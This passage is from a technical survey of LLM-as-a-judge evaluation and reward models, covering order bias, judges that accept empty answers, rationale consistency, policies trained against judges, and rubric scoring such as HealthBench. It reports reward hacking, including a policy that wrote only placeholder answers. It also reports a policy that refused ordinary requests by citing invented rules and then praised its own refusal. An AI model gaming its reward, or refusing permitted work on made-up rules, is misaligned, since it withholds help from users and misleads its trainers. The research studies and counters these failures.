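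Expected scores produce fewer ties than stated scores, but they can also produce more wrong verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports 100 repeated comparisons of two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was successful. With stated scores from 1 to 5, the judge favoured the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times. Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct verdicts, so expected scores gained about 13 over chance tie-breaking. A 20-point scale raised the number of correct verdicts to 77. Across many pairs of attempts, one expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 stated scores.

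Computing an expected score requires token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. For GPT-5.5, the researchers passed the model's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed the expected score from Gemini's probabilities. This raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1% and eliminated ties, which had made up 10.9% of comparisons.

### Order effects

When a judge compares two responses, their order can decide the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. They limited each summary to about a tenth of the article's length because, without a limit, the longer summary won 74% of the time. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on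 the judge and the prompt's layout. Choosing at random would have changed it in 50%.

The layout often determined which position the judge favoured. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before them and the second if it came after. DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from one summary to the other when the article moved.

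Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the order of the responses when they can't tell which is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers some support. Its four judges agreed with the JudgeBench answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order left the verdict unchanged, but on 47% to 51%, about chance, where swapping changed it. A verdict that changes with the order is therefore a useful warning that the judge can't tell which response is better.

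Judges vary widely in how strongly they favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the gap between the first response's win rate and 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning models and the most capable models. It reflects only a judge's net preference, so a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on equally many others would have a gap of zero. *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded which position, if either, the judge favoured for each pair of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once.

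A common remedy is to judge both orders and average the scores, which cancels a constant bias toward one position but requires twice as many judgments. Zarei and colleagues instead let the judges answer "equal" and had them assess the summaries on separate criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Some of the agreement consists of "equal" verdicts in both orders, which are consistent but do not help to choose a response.

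### Credit for empty answers

Developers also use judges to check answers against a known solution when a simple program can't. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave such judges ten responses with no content, including lone punctuation marks and stock phrases that usually introduce a solution. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66.2% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 10.4%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each accepted less than 1%. A policy can learn to exploit this weakness during training. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that soon wrote only placeholder answers.

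Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably stop it from accepting empty answers and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, with every opening sentence labelled as wrong. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost no empty answers, including kinds absent from its training data. It still agreed closely with human markers, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

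### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge may pick the right response for the wrong reason, such as its formatting. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their choice. GPT-5 split the explanations for 1,000 pairs into separate points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. Each pair had three to seven points, such as "response A leaves out the product name".

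The judge being tested lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares its reasons with the human ones and rates each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't earn credit several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

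where *N* is the number of pairs, *H<sub>k</sub>* is the number of human reasons for pair *k*, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is the highest total match that the one-to-one rule allows. If a judge fully matches two of four human reasons and half matches a third, it scores 2.5 / 4, or 0.625, on that pair.

One pair of responses was two short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B because A omitted the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, though they also noted that B left out a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the four human points, but o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini favored B for its emoji, its clear labels and its statement of the character limit, and did not check whether A had kept to that limit.

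The same difference appeared across the dataset. Among 19 models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The measure barely depended on which language model did the matching, and it ranked judges similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs. However, a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the experts did not mention, so a low score is not always a fault.

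Wang, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Here it means only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and the experiments provide no evidence of an intent to deceive.

The researchers then used GRPO to train judges with a reward that multiplies two numbers. One is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other measures how well the reasons match, with more credit when matching reasons come early in the list:

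$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

*H* is the number of human reasons, *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the experts preferred A in the dose example, noting that B's division is wrong and that A gives no advice. If a judge lists the division error first and B's friendly tone second, then chooses A, its reward is 1/2. If it reverses the two reasons but still chooses A, its reward is 1/4. If it chooses B, its reward is 0.

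| Judge | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rewarding reasons improved accuracy on both benchmarks, even though neither benchmark scores reasons. Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero under the combined reward. On creative writing, where the data came from different annotators, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, so much of the improvement may be specific to the kind of data used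 in training. The method also needs human explanations, which are expensive to collect.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) trains a judge to find the differences that matter between two responses before it decides. The judge lists the differences, marks each as material or superficial, turns the material ones into criteria, and applies these to both responses to reach a verdict. To create training examples, a larger model writes the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, which makes it harder to tailor the criteria to a preferred response. The reward again multiplies a score for the verdict's correctness by a score for how well the judge's evidence matches the reference points. Claims beyond the number of reference points don't count, so padding the list doesn't raise the reward.

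On pairs from HelpSteer3, the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence was 22.5% after training on verdicts alone and 4.6% with the full method. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.7%. A language model wrote the reference evidence, so these figures measure agreement with that model's explanation of the human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, lower than both larger Qwen judges trained on reasons.

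### Whether a stated reason caused the verdict

A judge may give the same reasons as humans without having used them to reach its verdict. When the Qwen team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A more direct way to test what caused a verdict is to change something irrelevant, then see whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions it.

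In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges by adding false labels to pairs of responses. The labels dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025, and the researchers then swapped them. On factual questions, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Neither judge's explanations mentioned the dates. Two other judges mentioned them in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but the labels still affected their verdicts. The judges had to give the verdict before the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict.

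When a judge writes its reason first, the reason can influence the verdict, but so can other things. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, warns that misleading labels can shape a judge's explanations as well as its verdicts. A true reason may also be only part of what caused the verdict. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a machine-learning study design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose the sound design when the two were shown in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. So it could recognise the flaw, but the order still affected its choice.

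The reason a judge gives is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If a judge prefers response B and cites its clear explanation, a developer can rewrite B in a terse style, keep the 8 ml dose, and check whether the judge still prefers it. Correcting only the division in B would show whether the judge takes the dose into account.

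## Training against a judge

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of responses, but a policy's responses change during training, so a judge that does well on the benchmark can still produce a poor policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

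On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The two judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot establish that bad reasons caused the collapse. But Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that required both a correct verdict and matching reasons, and training against those judges produced better policies. Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team rewarded their judges in a similar way and report a 7% gain in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's responses with those of a baseline model.

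### Reasoning judges and a shared weakness

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than direct judges, which give only a score. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Direct judges learned to output the score, while reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which gave higher rewards for scores closer to the reference. The researchers then used each judge's expected score as the reward to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests, again with GRPO.

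Every policy trained with a direct judge hacked that judge. The training score climbed towards 9 while the reference score rose and then fell, as happens with classifiers. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The researchers read roughly 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped answering requests. It refused, cited an invented rule that banned the request, added text suggesting that the response had ended, and then praised its own refusal. Asked the dose question, such a policy might invent a ban on calculating doses. The reference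 judge gave these outputs high scores even though its prompt warned against responses crafted to win them, and more specific warnings did not help.

GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, also overrated the outputs. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. It scored 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its outputs included invented requirements that GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's. A gain on this benchmark, including the 7% that Wang and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence of better writing unless people also read the outputs.

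The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' reference scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct, given criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, imitated the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B direct | 87.8 | Low |
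| 8B reasoning, learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B reasoning, imitated the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses did not predict how well it worked in training, as the judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest produced policies with high reference scores. Policies also hacked the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned but had learned from scores alone. The successful judges had learned by imitating the reference judge's reasoning, and they needed to reason at length. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average trained higher-scoring policies than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote 43 did worst. The judge's size also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined, though less than those trained with a direct judge of the same size.

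A refusal that cites an invented rule does not help the person asking. The high reference scores therefore show only that the policy learned to exploit a weakness shared by the small judges and the large one, not that reasoning judges trained better policies.

### Direct judges and short stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached a different result with short stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. It picked the winner without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers used it to label other pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Direct judges learned to imitate its verdicts. Reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded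 the correct verdict but gave them no examples of how to reason.

The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO trained on the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The reference judge then compared stories from different policies and stages of training. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

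Reasoning judges matched the reference labels more often than direct judges at every size, but policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight settings, policies trained with direct judges peaked 126 points higher on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five settings, but these intervals leave out the variation between repeated training runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

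Accuracy poorly predicted how good a policy a judge would produce, even when comparing checkpoints of the same judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the policy trained against the later checkpoint was worse.

Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the DPO loss. Let Δ be the log ratio of the better story minus that of the worse one. If the judge labels the pair the wrong way round, the gradient changes by

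$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta$$

The effect of a mistake therefore depends on which pair the judge mislabels. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, mislabelling 20 of 100 pairs. The first judge's mistakes push the policy in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel. The second judge's mistakes all favour stories with a certain kind of opening, so they add up and the policy learns that opening. The researchers did not measure these directions, so the explanation is untested.

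In one setting with a direct judge, even the highest-rated version of the policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained against the direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm an advantage.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
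|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons in writing | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, answers directly |
| Training of direct judges | Imitation of scores | Imitation of verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the reference's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts alone |
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Form of verdict | Mostly scores from 0 to 9 | Choice between two stories |
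| Policy training | GRPO | Online DPO |
| More accurate on fixed data, at equal size | Reasoning judges | Reasoning judges |
| Higher reference scores in training | Reasoning judges | Direct judges, in seven of eight settings |

The results conflict less than the last row suggests. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on verdicts alone. When Liu and colleagues did the equivalent, policies hacked those judges much as they had hacked the direct ones. Both studies therefore found weaknesses in reasoning judges trained without examples of the reference judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues could not test training on such examples, the method that succeeded for Liu and colleagues, because the reference judge in their story study writes no reasoning. The form of the verdict probably doesn't explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues saw the same advantage for a reasoning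 judge when it compared pairs.

Another possibility is that each reference judge gave higher scores to policies trained against judges that resembled it. In the first study, the successful judges had copied the reference's reasoning, and the policy's tricks raised its scores from both. In the second, the direct judges shared the reference's format, model family and training method. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their original models when stories no longer resemble the training data. The reference and the direct judges might then agree because they started from similar models, regardless of the stories' quality.

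A shared format cannot be the whole explanation. The reasoning judges trained on scores alone had the same format as gpt-oss-120b, and policies still hacked them. The larger Qwen3 model used as a second opinion on the stories also answered directly, but it showed no clear preference for the direct judges' policies. Similarity in what the judges respond to explains the first study well, because the policy's outputs show the shared weakness. For the second study, this explanation is a plausible guess, and the task and the training algorithm could also have contributed.

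A crossed experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train two reference judges, one that reasons and one that answers directly, from the same base model and human labels. Each reference judge would label data for small judges of both kinds, all trained by the same method. Some of the small reasoning judges would also learn to imitate the reasoning produced by the reasoning reference judge. Researchers would then use each small judge to train a copy of the same policy on the same prompts, over several runs. Finally, both reference judges and human readers would compare the policies' outputs, with the identity of the training judge hidden.

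If resemblance between the training and reference judges explains the results, each reference judge will favour policies trained by judges of its own format, and human readers will agree with at most one of the reference judges. If reasoning itself helps, both reference judges and the readers will prefer policies trained by reasoning judges. The human evaluation need not be large. With 80 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 400 independent comparisons would cut it to about 5.

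### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Larger judges generally held up better in both studies. In the story study, increasing the size of direct judges up to 14 billion parameters kept improving the 4-billion-parameter policy trained against them. The benefit could come from the judge's own ability or from its lead over the policy. If it comes from the lead, a judge that works today will become unsafe to train against as policies improve.

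Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, state that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as the reward kept rising. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but weakening the judge lowers both its absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

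Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them with 12 combinations of policy and judge. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The policies solved GSM8K school maths problems, and each judge said whether the final answer was correct without reasoning or seeing the known answer. Wang measured a judge's initial ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The measure of how badly the policy fooled the judge was

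$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR<sub>0</sub> is that share before training. If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, *h* is 0.31/0.84, or 0.37.

Judges with a higher initial AUC had a lower *h*, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation between *h* and the judge's lead over the policy was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one comparison planned in advance, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a different policy, but was fooled 3.5 times sooner. These results favour the judge's own ability, rather than its lead, as the explanation. Wang cautions that 12 combinations cannot formally separate the two, partly because the lead is calculated from AUC. Only one judge was smaller than its policy,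 and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues remains largely untested.

Judge size did not reliably predict *h* across model families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with values between 0.37 and 0.85. A strict judge is not necessarily safe either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained policies on the same school problems and measured how many of their wrong answers the original judges accepted. The strictest judge's acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%, the highest final rate of the three judges.

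Training with these judges brought little improvement even at the start. In Wang's experiment, no combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any check. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. The fooled judges mostly accepted ordinary-looking solutions that contained a mistake. For example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

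Kenton and colleagues kept the judge and reduced hacking by adding a critic, which was the same policy with a different prompt. The critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded for winning. Accuracy reached 74.7% and held for many more training steps, compared with 77.3% from training on the known answers. The critic needed a limit of at most 150 words, because without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

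### What one developer gained and lost

Gnani.AI describes a larger-scale attempt in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a report on its model for English and eight Indian languages. For an unreleased version, the developers trained a 26-billion-parameter judge that scored 90.8% on *RM-Bench*, against 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge. They did not check it against human preferences in Indian languages. In policy training, the judge compared each of 16 responses with its neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, to cancel order effects.

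| Test | Change after training with the judge |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +13.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | +8.8 points |
| Instruction following in Indian languages | +4.4 points |
| Copying short answers out of a text, four tests | −24 to −38 F1 points |
| Translation | −17 points on the chrF++ scale |

On the copying tests, the policy found the answers about as often as before, but it put them in full sentences. F1 measures word overlap, so if the expected answer is "7.5 ml" and the policy writes "The parent should give 7.5 ml", the score falls from 1 to 0.5. The loss in translation was more serious. When the output was supposed to be in English, the share of outputs in the English alphabet fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the source text instead of translating it. The judge scored highly on *RM-Bench*, but that benchmark could not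 have revealed either problem because it covers chat, maths, code and safety.

The judge did not see the policy's reasoning, so Raj and colleagues added a separate reward to control the reasoning's length. A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut the average from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. A target length still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on AIME problems by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit.

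They also tried scoring 30% of the prompts with automatic checks of the answer. The training software discarded groups with identical rewards, which teach GRPO nothing. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all 16 responses pass or all fail is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

This is 44% when *p* is 0.95 and almost zero when *p* is 0.5. Many of the problems were nearly always solved or nearly always missed. The software discarded 35% to 49% of the checked groups but none of the groups scored by the judge. The intended 70:30 mix became roughly 80:20, and the developers stopped the run after 30 steps.

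Distillation worked better. An earlier version of the policy, from before training with the judge, supplied next-token probabilities for the new policy's responses, and the new policy learned to match them. This recovered 81% of the losses across six tests, although the training prompts included no translation or copying tasks. The policy kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and maths. It lost 2.6 points on an English instruction-following test and 4.8 on school maths in Indian languages, because matching the earlier version also changed behaviour that did not need repair.

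## Scoring against a written rubric

In rubric scoring, a judge scores a response against a list of weighted criteria written in advance for the prompt. Without a rubric, what counts in an overall score is left to the judge.

### The weighted sum

Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the criterion's weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual reward as

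$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Criteria with positive weights describe things a response should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a response scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults. Clipping replaces any negative result with 0.

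A rubric for the dose question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the working | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains how to space the doses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| States the daily maximum | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains when to seek help | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 (0.46) | 7 (0.54) |

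Response B outscores A despite giving the wrong dose because B's advice and tone earn 5 points, while A's correct dose earns 4. Raising the weight of the dose above 5 would put A ahead. Adding a negative criterion, such as −4 for recommending more than the prescribed dose, would also put A ahead by cutting B's score to 3/13, or 0.23.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words faults as positives instead, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so every weight is positive and counts toward the denominator. With 4 points for avoiding an overdose, A scores 10/17 (0.59) and B scores 7/17 (0.41). The gap is three points under either wording, but the negative wording can hide differences between very bad responses. Totals of −1 and −6 both become 0 after clipping, so those responses get the same reward in GRPO. The sign of each weight must also match the criterion's wording.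 A criterion that reads "does not mention the risk of overdose" needs a negative weight, or the sum rewards the omission.

Some judges give each criterion a graded score, such as the probability that the response meets it. A criterion's weight then only partly determines its effect on the total, because, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out, a judge may separate good from bad responses widely on one criterion and narrowly on another. Suppose the dose has four times the weight of the tone, and a judge scores the dose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but the tone 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. The dose then favors A by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, and the tone favors B by almost as much, 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.

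### One score for the whole list

Alternatively, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating:

$$r(x,y) = f\big(x,\, y,\, \{(c_i, \ell_i)\}\big)$$

*f* is the judge, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the text of a criterion and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is a label such as "essential" or "optional". Gunjal and colleagues ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying and give B a 3 despite its good advice, but the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other. This method needs fewer calls than judging each criterion separately. Rating 16 responses takes 16 calls, while separate verdicts on six criteria take 96 unless the judge decides several at once.

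Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and criteria for avoiding a fault 0.9. If the correct dose is essential, the tone optional and the other four criteria important, A scores 0.41 and B 0.59. Adding a criterion for avoiding an overdose puts A ahead, at 0.52 to 0.48. In their training experiments, the whole-list rating gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

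The choice of weights seldom matters much when scoring fixed responses. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of weighting and grouping the same criteria and verdicts in *From Structure to Validity*, and pairwise accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points. Aggregation matters more in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that scoring the same medical criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss in quality caused by a weighted sum.

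### Criteria from experts

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is the main example of a rubric collection written by experts. It contains 5,000 conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation has its own criteria, worth from −10 to +10 points, which cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

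*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one case of a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user, within the first two sentences, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The graded response mentioned fluids but met none of the other criteria that earn points, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points, because the response missed the 10 points for including it and also lost 10 for the omission.

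Papers differ on how the benchmark handles negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score at zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) clips only the average over all conversations. If two conversations score −0.5 and 0.5, the first method gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.

Experts often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the individual case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the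 odds of a split by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench responses, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

The weights also depend on judgement. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, argues that HealthBench gives no transparent rationale for ranking one criterion above another.

### Criteria from a reference answer

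Physicians can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them. GPT-4o wrote rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts, using each question and a reference answer that stood in for expert guidance. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the best policy trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating from the same judge. A similar experiment in science produced a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

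GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may reflect a better fit to that judge. GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers, so the smaller gain there does not have this problem. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric policies in the table used the whole-list rating.

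| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric added 12.0 points to the plain rating. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric added 7.8 points, about two thirds as much. Gunjal and colleagues state that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the rating with a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

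A reference answer also mattered more than the model that wrote the rubric. Rubrics written without a reference answer by six models, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, produced policies that scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Having a broad list of criteria seems to have helped more than weighting them. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

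The rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter one (24.9% and 25.0%).

A rubric of this kind inherits any mistake or debatable choice in the reference answer. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq for safety, and an essential criterion requires that figure. A response that argued for a different cautious starting dose would fail that criterion.

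### Criteria from preference pairs

Preference pairs are more plentiful than reference answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and ask for criteria that explain the choice. The model writes hard rules, which restate explicit requirements such as a length limit, and principles, which describe general qualities such as original expression. It then uses the rubric to judge the pair, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the recorded preference. They use the remaining examples to train two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that uses the rubric to pick the better of two responses.

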